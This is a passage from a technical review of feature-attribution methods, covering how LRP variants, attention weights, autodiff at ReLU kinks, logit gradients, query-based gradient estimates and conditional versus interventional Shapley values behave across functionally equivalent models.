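The first token's score gets 1.39 × (2 − 0.8 × 3) = −0.55, and the second token's score gets 0. The negative sign makes sense because more attention to the first token would lower the output towards 5. Of the attention weights' 3 units of relevance, −0.55 goes to the scores and the remaining 3.55 goes to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues accept this because softmax returns equal positive weights even when all the scores are zero, much as a linear layer with a bias returns a nonzero output for an input of zero.

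### Three factors

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (Weiqiu You and four co-authors, October 2025) tests the halving rule on two programs that compute y = x₁x₂x₃. One multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, and the other multiplies x₂ by x₃ first. Both return 24 at (2, 3, 4).

In the program for (x₁x₂)x₃, AttnLRP gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the intermediate product x₁x₂, which passes 6 to each of its factors. In the program for x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ gets 12, and x₂ and x₃ get 6 each.

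| Method | (x₁x₂)x₃ | x₁(x₂x₃) |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | (6, 6, 12) | (12, 6, 6) |
| Occlusion, baseline zero | (24, 24, 24) | (24, 24, 24) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline zero | (8, 8, 8) | (8, 8, 8) |

Occlusion gives 24 to every input because setting any input to zero makes the product zero. For integrated gradients, the slope with respect to x₁ at a fraction t of the way from the baseline is 3t × 4t = 12t². The average slope along the line is 4, and multiplying it by x₁ = 2 gives 8. The other two inputs also get 8.

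For a network made only of linear layers and products, AttnLRP is equivalent to gradient times input, except that it halves the gradient at each product. Gradient times input would give 24 to each of the three inputs. With AttnLRP, an input that passes through one product gets half of this, 12, and an input that passes through two gets a quarter, 6. The scores therefore depend on how the program groups the multiplications. Halving gives the correct Shapley values for a single product, but applying it twice doesn't give the Shapley values of the whole function, which are (8, 8, 8).

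CP-LRP passes this test if x₃ is the value in both programs, because x₃ then receives all 24 units in each. But if the programmer calls x₁ the value instead, x₁ receives all 24 units, although the function hasn't changed. CP-LRP is therefore not implementation invariant either, unless something outside the function fixes which factor is the value.

### Two networks that read digits

You et al. also tried this on trained networks, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with each image shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. Their networks used linear attention, which leaves out softmax, so the multiplications can be done in either order because (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are equal.

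With 196 pixels and lists of length 32, as in this experiment, the second order takes about a sixth as many multiplications, so a programmer could switch to it just to make the model faster.

The two networks shared the same weights, classified 85 percent of the digits correctly and differed only in the order. The researchers computed the correlation between the two networks' explanations, and between each explanation and occlusion:

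| Method | Between networks | With occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |

Of the three methods, only AttnLRP gave a different explanation when the order of multiplication changed. For (QKᵀ)V, it assigns half of the relevance to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. For Q(KᵀV), it assigns half to the queries and a quarter each to the keys and values. Every pixel contributes to the queries, keys and values, which may explain why the two sets of scores are still similar.

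Integrated gradients pass the invariance test perfectly, but they tend to rank pixels in the opposite order from occlusion. This may be partly because the researchers divided each map by its total so that it summed to 1. Dividing by a negative total reverses the sign of every score, which could turn a positive correlation for an image into a negative one. The division would not affect the comparison between the two networks for integrated gradients, because their maps are identical.

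### Attention with softmax

Standard attention applies softmax between the two multiplications, so they can't be regrouped this way. You and colleagues say only that standard attention may have the same problem. A small example settles the question for AttnLRP's rules.

Suppose the query weights in an attention layer are all zero. Every score is then zero for every input, so all tokens get equal attention weights and the layer outputs the average of their values. A linear layer with fixed weights can compute the same average. For values of 4 and 8, both layers output 6.

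In the linear layer, the epsilon rule assigns relevance of 2 and 4 to the two values. In the attention layer, AttnLRP assigns them 1 and 2 and sends the other 3 units to the attention weights. The softmax rule multiplies by the scores, which are zero, so those 3 units disappear. CP-LRP assigns 2 and 4 in both cases.

Software that rescales heatmaps would hide the difference if this were the whole network. But transformers also have skip connections, and relevance that bypasses the attention layer isn't halved, so the relative amounts of relevance along the two routes depend on whether the program computed the average with attention.

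### Agreement with occlusion on BERT

You and your colleagues next compared the two rules on BERT, a 12-layer transformer for text. You used versions trained to classify short movie-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDB) as positive or negative. For occlusion, you masked one token at a time.

They also removed many tokens in sequence, starting with either the ones a method ranked lowest or the ones it ranked highest. If the ranking is good, the output should stay high in the first case and fall quickly in the second. The "removal" columns give the difference between the average outputs in the two cases, so higher is better.

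| Method | SST: correlation with occlusion | SST: removal | IMDB: correlation with occlusion | IMDB: removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with occlusion far better than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP does slightly better on removal. On IMDB, the two agree with occlusion almost equally well, and CP-LRP does better on removal.

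You et al. attribute AttnLRP's weaker agreement with occlusion to its softmax rule, which relies on slopes at the current scores. If several scores are large but similar, the attention weights are nearly equal and the slopes are a poor guide to what would happen if a token were removed. To find which layers were responsible, they switched only some layers from AttnLRP to CP-LRP. On SST, switching the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, which was higher than switching all twelve achieved, while switching the first six raised it only to 0.29.

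They conclude that the softmax rule causes the most trouble in the middle and later layers. Their IMDB results support this less clearly. Switching the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while switching the first nine raised it to 0.30.

### Whether occlusion is a fair yardstick

All these correlations use occlusion as the ground truth. Occlusion is implementation invariant, but it can miss redundant features. A long review usually contains several words that express the same opinion, and You et al. suggest that this overlap explains the small gap between the two rules on IMDB. They also acknowledge that masking can produce inputs unlike the training data.

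Their own removal test gives another reason for caution, because occlusion scores 3.14 on IMDB, about half as much as either LRP rule. A method that matched occlusion perfectly would therefore do worse on this test than AttnLRP and CP-LRP. The test isn't neutral either, since it also relies on masking tokens, but it masks many tokens together.

Achtibat and colleagues found that AttnLRP had a larger advantage in a similar removal test on bigger models. With Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, AttnLRP scored 2.50 on IMDB reviews and CP-LRP scored 1.72. They also gave Mixtral 8x7b questions whose answers appeared in an accompanying text. The token that AttnLRP ranked highest was part of the answer 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for CP-LRP. Mixtral has additional softmax functions and products outside its attention layers, so AttnLRP's special rules apply to more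 of its operations. On Flan-T5-XL, which lacks these, the figures were 94 and 91 percent.

Masking may not work for evaluating explanations of image models. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani et al., 2026) examined Faithfulness Correlation, a common measure of whether masking the regions an explanation scores highly changes the output. Across 118 combinations of model and explanation method, its average stayed between −0.07 and 0.09, while its value for individual images typically varied by 0.23. Hiding part of an image barely changed these models' predictions, so the measure couldn't separate good explanations from bad ones. *HiLRP* used agreement with sampled Shapley values instead.

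None of these disputes affects the invariance result. The scores (6, 6, 12) and (12, 6, 6) contradict each other whichever yardstick is right.

### Treating attention as one step

You et al. propose canonizing whole attention blocks, as others do with batch normalization, but leave the details to future work. Achtibat et al.'s rule already handles the three-factor product, because it covers products of any number of factors and gives each factor an equal share. A canonizer that merged the two multiplications into one would therefore produce (8, 8, 8) for both programs, the same as integrated gradients.

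A full attention block is harder because the product of the queries and keys passes through softmax before it is multiplied by the values. Merging these steps into one function doesn't determine which rule to use for it, so someone would have to choose one. Using integrated gradients for the whole block would make the result independent of the order of multiplication inside it, but would take many backward passes through the block instead of one.

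*Playing the Network Backward* takes a partial step in this direction. It keeps the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does, and merges their multiplication with the layer that computes the values. Merging them affects its version of LRP because that version handles positive and negative contributions separately. If a value of 1 comes from 3 − 2, the two-step calculation has a positive contribution of 1, whereas the merged one has a positive contribution of 3 and a negative one of 2.

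On a vision transformer, the best setting of this method placed 71 percent of its positive relevance inside the labeled object, compared with 64 percent for AttnLRP, but AttnLRP did better when the researchers removed pixels in order of relevance. The merger also settles only one choice of how to group the multiplications, and queries and keys still receive no relevance.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches LRP rules to the individual operations that software records as a model runs, rather than to large blocks. This makes LRP easier to use on new architectures, but the explanation follows the program's sequence of operations, so a rule that depends on how operations are grouped will still give different results.

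HiLRP sorts the operations of vision transformers into four types, including products of two activations, and gives each type a rule. Nishankar and colleagues chose CP-LRP's treatment of attention because it preserved 82 percent of the relevance in their test, compared with 29 percent for AttnLRP's. They kept it even though AttnLRP located the object better on one standard vision transformer, where its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object in 78 percent of images, compared with 70 percent for HiLRP.

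They care about conservation because its failure can go unnoticed. When they extended AttnLRP to two models with linear attention without adding the missing rules, the scores in each heatmap added up to zero, yet the highest-scoring pixel still fell inside the object in 84 percent of images for one model and 93 percent for the other. Checking the sum would catch this error but not a change of grouping, because (6, 6, 12) and (12, 6, 6) both add up to 24.

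### Attention weights as explanations

Many researchers have used the attention weights as the explanation instead of applying these rules. A heatmap of the weights takes no extra computation and seems to show which words the model used.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this practice. They studied BiLSTMs, networks that read a text in both directions, so each word's activations also carry information about its neighbours. On IMDB, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradient scores averaged 0.37, and the correlation with occlusion was about 0.30. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65.

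Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model the same. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". They found very different weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same output, 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006. They argued that the two sets of weights are equally plausible as explanations, yet "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

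This resembles a failure of implementation invariance, but Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text. They did not build a second model that would produce those weights by itself, let alone one that matched the original on every input.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected mainly that the part of the network that computes attention is trained together with the rest, so replacing its output by hand breaks the connection between them. They also argued that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

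To make a fairer test, they trained complete adversarial models to give predictions similar to an ordinary model's, but with attention weights as different as possible. They succeeded, though the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found. They also used the weights from each model to guide a simpler network that processed each word separately. On IMDB, this network scored 0.905 with the ordinary model's weights and 0.700 with the adversarial model's, where 1 is perfect. But on a medical dataset about anemia, the scores were 0.931 and 0.932, so the adversarial weights were just as useful there.

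Some classifiers hardly depend on attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced a news classifier to give every word equal weight, its score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped the news datasets from their later tests because attention can't explain much about a model that works almost as well without it.

Under the strict definition, attention weights are not implementation invariant. Transformers run several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. If a head's value weights are all zero, it adds nothing to the output, whatever its query and key weights are. An explanation that averages attention over the heads would change with those query and key weights, even though the function stayed the same. Trained models rarely contain a head that adds exactly nothing, so this example doesn't show how misleading attention is in practice.

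*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of the evidence in the original dispute came from BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention layer. Transformers have many layers, and attention rollout combines them by multiplying their tables of attention weights. In tests on BERT by You and colleagues, rollout's correlation with occlusion was only 0.08 on SST and 0.04 on IMDB. Attention weights also leave out the values and everything that happens between attention layers.

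*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that the debate has neither proved nor disproved that attention explains predictions, but people still use attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws relevant to a legal case, presents attention over the sentences of the case as a partial explanation. To support this, it removes the sentences with the most attention and checks whether the prediction changes. This check is a form of occlusion, and running it on every sentence would give an explanation that doesn't need the attention weights.

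## When computed gradients depend on the program

Backpropagation gives the same gradient for networks that compute the same function, except possibly at inputs where an operation inside the network has a kink, such as when a ReLU receives exactly 0. At those inputs, the gradient that software returns can depend on how the program is written, and it can be wrong even when the network's overall function is smooth.

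### A wrong derivative at zero

These two programs compute the same function:

F(x) = x

F(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The derivative of this function is 1 everywhere. ReLU has no derivative at 0, so software needs a convention. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020) notes that the widely used machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch both return 0 there. At x = 0, backpropagation through the first program returns the correct derivative, 1, but backpropagation through the second multiplies both routes by 0 and returns 0.

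Kakade and Lee (2018) give this example and a worse one in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*. The expression 10x − 9(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) also equals x, but its computed derivative at 0 is 10. Changing the slope s that software assigns to ReLU at 0 doesn't help. The computed derivative of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at 0 would be 2s, which is correct only if s is 1/2. But ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) also equals x, and its computed derivative there would be s² + s, which is correct only if s is about 0.618.

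Kakade and Lee solve this by picking a random direction and giving each ReLU the slope it would have if the input moved slightly that way. If x moves up from 0 in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), only the first ReLU is active, and the derivative is 1. If x moves down, only the second is active, and the derivative is again 1 because the two minus signs cancel. For programs that meet a condition on how they branch, this procedure finds the correct gradient wherever the function is smooth, and it takes at most six times as long as computing the function.

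### What the software differentiates

Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, explain what standard software computes at kinks. They describe a program as a set of smooth formulas with a rule that selects one for each input. The software differentiates the selected formula and ignores the rule. For ReLU, the formulas are 0 and x. If the rule selects 0 whenever x ≤ 0, the computed derivative at 0 is 0. If it selects 0 only when x < 0, the computed derivative at 0 is 1, although both programs give the same outputs.

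At x = 0, both ReLUs in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) use the formula 0, so the whole program uses the formula 0 − 0. This formula has the same value as x at that point, but its slope is 0 instead of 1.

A programmer can use this to produce any gradient. ReLU(−x) + x equals ReLU(x), but at x = 0 TensorFlow computes a derivative of 1 for the first expression and 0 for the second. Subtracting the second from the first gives a function that is always 0 but has a computed derivative of 1 at x = 0. Someone could multiply this function by 1,000, shift it to any input and add it to a model. This would change the model's computed gradient at that input by 1,000 without changing its outputs. Bolte and Pauwels proved that no useful definition of a derivative for functions can cover everything the software returns, because such a definition would have to allow every number at every point.

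They also proved that the computed gradient is correct except on the boundaries between formulas, which take up no volume, and that adding up computed gradients along a straight line gives the correct total change in output, whichever program the software differentiates. Integrated gradients therefore keeps its completeness property in software.

The individual scores can still be wrong. If the program computes F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ directly, integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1) gives (1, −1). If it computes the same function as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), both ReLUs receive exactly 0 at every point on the line, and the scores are (0, 0). Both pairs add up to the correct total, 0, so checking the sum would not reveal the error. Adding a little random noise to each point would correct the scores, because noisy points almost never land exactly on a kink.

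*Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026) calls Bolte and Pauwels's work a major breakthrough, but the behaviour that work describes still occurs. Even at a real kink in a function, software can return a gradient outside the range of the slopes on either side. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, gives the example 2·ReLU(x) − ⅓·ReLU(−x). Its slope is 1/3 to the left of 0 and 2 to the right, so any value between them would be defensible at 0, but backpropagation returns 0.

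### How often software lands on a kink

With exact arithmetic and random weights, a ReLU would almost never receive exactly 0, but computers round numbers, which makes exact zeros more common. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) measured how often the slope assigned at zero matters by comparing backpropagation with slopes of 0 and 1. A programmer can also change the computed slope at zero without changing the convention, because ReLU(x) + s(ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + x) always equals ReLU(x) but has a computed derivative of s at 0.

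Bertoin and colleagues trained two copies of a network on MNIST, with the same starting weights and the same sequence of examples. The copies stayed identical until step 65, when a hidden unit received an input of exactly 0 and their weights diverged. This happened with 32-bit numbers, the default in PyTorch and TensorFlow, but not with 64-bit numbers.

The researchers then drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers. For each set, they ran all of MNIST through the network in small batches and compared the two gradients:

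| Precision | Sets of weights with at least one differing batch | Batches that differed | Median difference, relative to the gradient's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% | 0.05% | 117 |
| 32 bits | 40% | 0.0002% | 25 |
| 64 bits | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The 40 percent figure makes the problem look more common than it is, because a set of weights counts toward it if even one batch in the whole dataset differs. At 32 bits, only about one batch in 500,000 differed, though the differences were very large. The measured gradients are also those of the training error with respect to the weights, whereas an explanation uses the gradient of an output with respect to the input. Backpropagation sends both through the same ReLUs, so exact zeros can affect either, but the percentages may not be the same for explanations.

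Some inputs are much more likely than others to land on a kink. In a ReLU network without biases, every ReLU receives exactly 0 when the image is completely black, and black is a common baseline.

Flat areas of an image cause a similar problem for max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small patch. If four activations tie, the software needs a rule for assigning the gradient. Boustany wrote one program that returns (1, 0, 0, 0) and another that returns (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). In 64-bit tests on networks with max pooling, the choice of program changed the weight gradients only by rounding errors. At 16 bits, the difference was larger for every set of weights.

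Higher precision would not make heatmaps agree in the same way. When four identical patches tie, each would contribute the same amount to the weight gradient, so that gradient is the same whichever patch the program picks. But the patches are in different places in the image, so the choice changes which pixels get the credit.

### Logits and probabilities

Away from kinks, the gradient is safe from changes to the program, but only if the output being explained stays the same. A classifier first computes a logit, or raw score, for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities p:

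pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Adding the same amount t to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(t), so the probabilities don't change. t can be any function of the input.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, A and B, with logits 2x₁ for A and x₂ for B. Adding 10x₂ to both gives 2x₁ + 10x₂ and 11x₂. At (1, 1), both versions give A a probability of 0.73. With (0, 0) as the baseline for occlusion, the explanations for class A are:

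| Output explained | Method | Original | With 10x₂ added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Gradient | (2, 0) | (2, 10) |
| Logit | Occlusion | (2, 0) | (2, 10) |
| Probability | Gradient | (0.39, −0.20) | (0.39, −0.20) |
| Probability | Occlusion | (0.46, −0.15) | (0.46, −0.15) |

Raising x₂ favours B and so makes A less likely. The original logit explanation does not show this effect, and the altered one makes x₂ look like the strongest evidence for A. Occlusion is no more reliable than the gradient, even though it uses only outputs.

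The two versions are equivalent if F is the probability but not if F is the logit, so neither method violates implementation invariance here.

The probability's gradient is unaffected because

∇pₖ = pₖ · (∇zₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ),

where ∇ stands for the gradient. The formula subtracts the average gradient of all the logits, so anything they share cancels.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified VGG19 by summing the activations in the top-left corner of the last pooling layer and adding 10 times that sum to every logit. In their examples, Grad-CAM heatmaps based on logits moved to the top-left corner, whether the image showed a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Heatmaps based on probabilities stayed the same. The cancelling units that Rao and colleagues inserted into VGG19 had not affected Grad-CAM's last-layer heatmaps, so a method that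 is unaffected by one rewrite may still fail on another.

Lerma and Lucas point out that further training would not remove the added term. The training error depends only on the probabilities, so its gradient with respect to the term is zero. They suggest that, for the same reason, ordinary training could leave a network with a term like this by accident.

### Why logit heatmaps usually look sensible

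Logit gradients often highlight the right object, which is surprising if they can be almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, suggest that the logits also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like. One can treat exp(zₖ) as proportional to the joint probability of the image and class k. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of zₖ then shows which changes would make the image more typical of class k. This gradient can highlight the object clearly without showing how the classifier distinguishes it from other classes.

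To test this idea, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, in four ways. One was ordinary training. Another, score matching, brought the implicit image model closer to the real images, and a third pushed it further away. The last penalised large gradients. To check the implicit models, they started from random inputs, adjusted them to raise the logit of a chosen class, and measured how often a separate classifier recognised that class:

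| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Reverse of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least relevant and measured how much accuracy remained. The networks trained with score matching and with the gradient penalty kept the most accuracy, and those trained with the reverse of score matching kept the least.

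Some of this could be because the better networks were more robust to missing pixels, so Srinivas and Fleuret repeated the test on the ordinary network alone, using each of the four sets of gradients to rank pixels. The gradients from score matching and the gradient penalty predicted the ordinary network's behaviour better than its own gradients did. This fits the hypothesis, since gradients that show where the object is can be useful for any competent classifier. It also suggests that a heatmap can do well on this test without containing much information about the network it is supposed to explain.

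Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training would produce a good implicit image model, and why the gradient penalty, which isn't designed to produce one, generated the most recognisable images. They advise against explanations based on logit gradients and recommend that pixel-deletion tests measure changes in probability or accuracy instead of logits, because logits have the same problem there.

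Researchers still use logits widely. Sarpong and Commey define the output to be explained as the logit whenever a model has several classes, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) explains the logit of the predicted class. One reason to prefer logits is that a probability's gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident. In the two-class example, this gradient equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.20 when p is 0.73 but 0.001 when p is 0.999.

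The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), avoid both problems in this example. They depend only on the probability, so adding the same term to every logit cannot change them. With two classes, they equal the difference between the logits, so their gradient has no shrinking factor. Here that difference is 2x₁ − x₂, and its gradient is (2, −1) in both versions.

### Gradients from outputs alone

Anyone who can query a model can estimate its gradient by changing one feature at a time:

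∂F/∂xᵢ ≈ [F(x + heᵢ) − F(x)] / h,

where h is a small step and x + heᵢ is the input with h added to feature i. *MAFT* (2024), a method for testing whether neural networks treat people fairly, uses this formula. Its error is proportional to h for smooth functions. For x₁² + x₂² at (2, 3), a step of 0.001 gives (4.001, 6.001), and the exact gradient is (4, 6).

At x = 0, this formula correctly gives 1 for both x and ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), while backpropagation can fail there. At a real kink, such as ReLU at 0, the result depends on the direction of the step (1 for a step up, 0 for a step down), but it is still the same for equivalent programs.

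The step h can't be too small, because dividing by a small h magnifies rounding errors in the outputs. If each output is off by up to 0.0000001, a step of 0.001 can add an error of 0.0002 to the gradient, while a step of 0.000001 can add 0.2.

The larger problem is the number of queries, which is n + 1 for a gradient over n features. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 features, so a single gradient takes 150,529 queries, and integrated gradients with 50 points takes about 7.5 million. Backpropagation finds all the rates together. For programs made of additions and multiplications, Kakade and Lee cite a proof that computing the output and its full gradient takes at most five times as long as computing the output alone.

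Random noise can reduce the number of queries. In *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) add a different random number to every feature, multiply the model's output by each of these numbers, and divide by the variance of the noise. Averaging the results over many queries gives the gradient of a slightly blurred version of the function. Each query provides some information about every feature, but the estimates are very noisy for large images. Zhang and colleagues reduce this noise by changing only one random rectangle at a time. They also demonstrate the method on GPT-Vision, a closed model whose gradients outsiders cannot compute.

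GEEX, the method from *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, applies the same principle to integrated gradients. It makes 5,000 queries at random points along the line from the baseline to the input, with random noise added to each. Its inventors, Cai and Wunder, compared it with other methods by deleting pixels in order of their scores and measuring the average share of the model's confidence that was lost. Higher is better:

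| Method | Uses | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.881 |
| GEEX | Outputs | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.795 |
| RISE | Outputs | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.766 |
| LIME | Outputs | 0.865 | 0.817 | 0.693 |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | 0.884 | 0.840 | 0.378 |
| Estimated gradient | Outputs | 0.883 | 0.838 | 0.381 |
| Random order | Nothing | 0.309 | 0.357 | 0.400 |

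SmoothGrad averages the ordinary gradient over noisy copies of the input, and the estimated gradient approximates roughly the same quantity from queries to the model. The two methods give almost identical results, and neither beats a random order on ImageNet.

GEEX matched integrated gradients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but fell behind on ImageNet. Images in the first two datasets have 784 pixels, so 5,000 queries would be enough for six full gradients with the one-feature-at-a-time formula. The ImageNet classifier's inputs had 268,203 features, so 5,000 queries are less than 2 percent of what that formula would need for one gradient. Cai and Wunder found that GEEX's score moved closer to that of integrated gradients with more queries. The gap also depends on the test. When they replaced deleted pixels with random values instead of the baseline, integrated gradients scored 0.916 on ImageNet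 and GEEX 0.906.

With the same random seed, GEEX gives identical scores to two models that compute the same function, after any number of queries. Cai and Wunder are therefore too cautious when they state that GEEX satisfies implementation invariance once it has drawn enough samples.

*GEFA* (Cai, Ardoin and Wunder, 2025) presents a more general framework for estimating attributions from queries. *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI* uses an image-generating diffusion model to estimate only the part of the gradient that corresponds to realistic changes in the image.

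White-box access therefore only makes computing gradients faster and more precise, because a model's outputs already determine its gradient wherever the gradient exists. Outputs alone do not determine DeepLIFT scores, which differ between the ReLU networks f and g even though the two networks give the same output for every input.

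## Models that agree on real data but not on every input

Functionally equivalent models must agree even on inputs that never occur in practice. Suppose a dataset contains the same measurement twice, so its two features x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The models f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and g(x₁, x₂) = x₂ then agree on every real case, so real data cannot distinguish them.

The explanations of f and g are nevertheless opposites. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), occlusion, the gradient and integrated gradients all give (1, 0) for f and (0, 1) for g. None of these methods violates implementation invariance, because f and g are not functionally equivalent. At (1, 0), f returns 1 and g returns 0. No real case looks like (1, 0), but occlusion has to query it to compute its scores.

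Many other models also fit the data. For any number c, the model x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂) gives the same outputs on real cases, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal in them. Occlusion gives it the scores (1 + c, −c), so c = 10 produces (11, −10). In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues show that the same freedom exists whenever the features in a dataset obey constraints of this kind. They also note that others have used this freedom to make models look fairer than they are.

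### Filling in missing features from the data

One could demand more than implementation invariance and require a method to give two models the same explanation if they agree on every input that occurs in the data. Conditional Shapley values meet this requirement. When only the features in S are known, they average the model's output over the cases that match those known values:

v(S) = E[F(X) | X_S = x_S],

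where X is a random case from the data. Interventional Shapley values, also called marginal, instead draw the missing features from the whole dataset, whatever the known features are. KernelSHAP does this when it uses background examples. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two approaches generally agree only if the features are independent.

If x₁ and x₂ average zero, the outputs at (1, 1) are:

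| Features known | f, conditional | g, conditional | f, interventional | g, interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Conditional values give both models the same explanation because they evaluate the models only on realistic inputs. The drawback is that they give x₂ half the credit for f's output, although f never uses x₂.

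No method can give unread features a score of zero, give f and g the same explanation, and still have complete scores. The first property means x₂ scores 0 under f and x₁ scores 0 under g. If the explanations are also the same, both features score 0 under both models, and the scores can't add up to the output's rise of 1. This happens with occlusion if it fills in the missing feature from the other one, because removing either copy then changes nothing and both models get (0, 0).

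A feature the model ignores can get credit even if it only imperfectly matches a feature the model uses. In an example from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ matches it with probability p. At (1, 1), the conditional score of x₂ under f is (2p − 1)/4, which is 0 when p is 0.5, 0.2 when p is 0.9 and 0.25 when the features always match. The scores of x₁ and x₂ add up to 0.5 in each case.

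Conditional scores also depend on which features the dataset contains, including those the model doesn't use. If the dataset had a third copy, x₃, each feature would get 1/3, even though f is the same. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found this effect in health survey data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit and the other features' scores fell.

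Another difficulty is that the conditional distribution is usually unknown. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, describe what can happen when the distribution is estimated only from cases that match exactly. Suppose a patient's exact age, weight and blood pressure each appear nowhere else in the data. Any one of these values then identifies the patient, so v(S) equals the model's full output for that patient for every set except the empty one, and all features get equal scores regardless of the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to a dataset of 442 diabetes patients would have this effect on every explanation. Averaging over similar patients avoids this problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

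Researchers therefore estimate the distribution with a second model. Frye and colleagues trained generative models, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models for tables. The explanation then also depends on the quality of the second model.

A developer can instead keep the same explanation method and train a model that uses both copies. Any model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits the data if w₁ + w₂ = 1. A training penalty on w₁² + w₂² favours equal weights of 0.5, and interventional Shapley values are then (0.5, 0.5). This time the credit for x₂ is correct because the model uses it. But someone who has to explain an existing model can't replace it.

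*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) proposes reporting one score for each group of dependent features. Adding up the interventional scores gives the pair a score of 1 under both f and g. The explanations then agree but no longer show which copy each model uses.

### True to the model or true to the data

When Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP in 2017, they defined its scores with conditional averages but approximated these with interventional averages, which are easier to calculate. Later researchers disagreed about whether to correct the calculation or the definition.

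Aas and colleagues corrected the calculation, arguing that when only some features are known, a conditional average estimates the model's prediction with the smallest expected squared error. They warn that scores that assume independent features can be very wrong, even for a linear model. However, they measure the error against conditional Shapley values, so the warning applies only if those are the right target.

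Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. They distinguish real-world features from the numbers entered into the model. The two copies of a measurement always match in the real world, but someone can enter a different number for each. They therefore define the effect of an input as what happens when someone sets it and leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, which is what interventional values measure.

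Sundararajan and Najmi also object to crediting features that the model doesn't use. Their linear model for the diabetes data had a weight of zero on seven of the ten features, but conditional Shapley values gave those features nonzero scores. Anyone using these scores to check whether a model uses a feature could wrongly conclude that it does.

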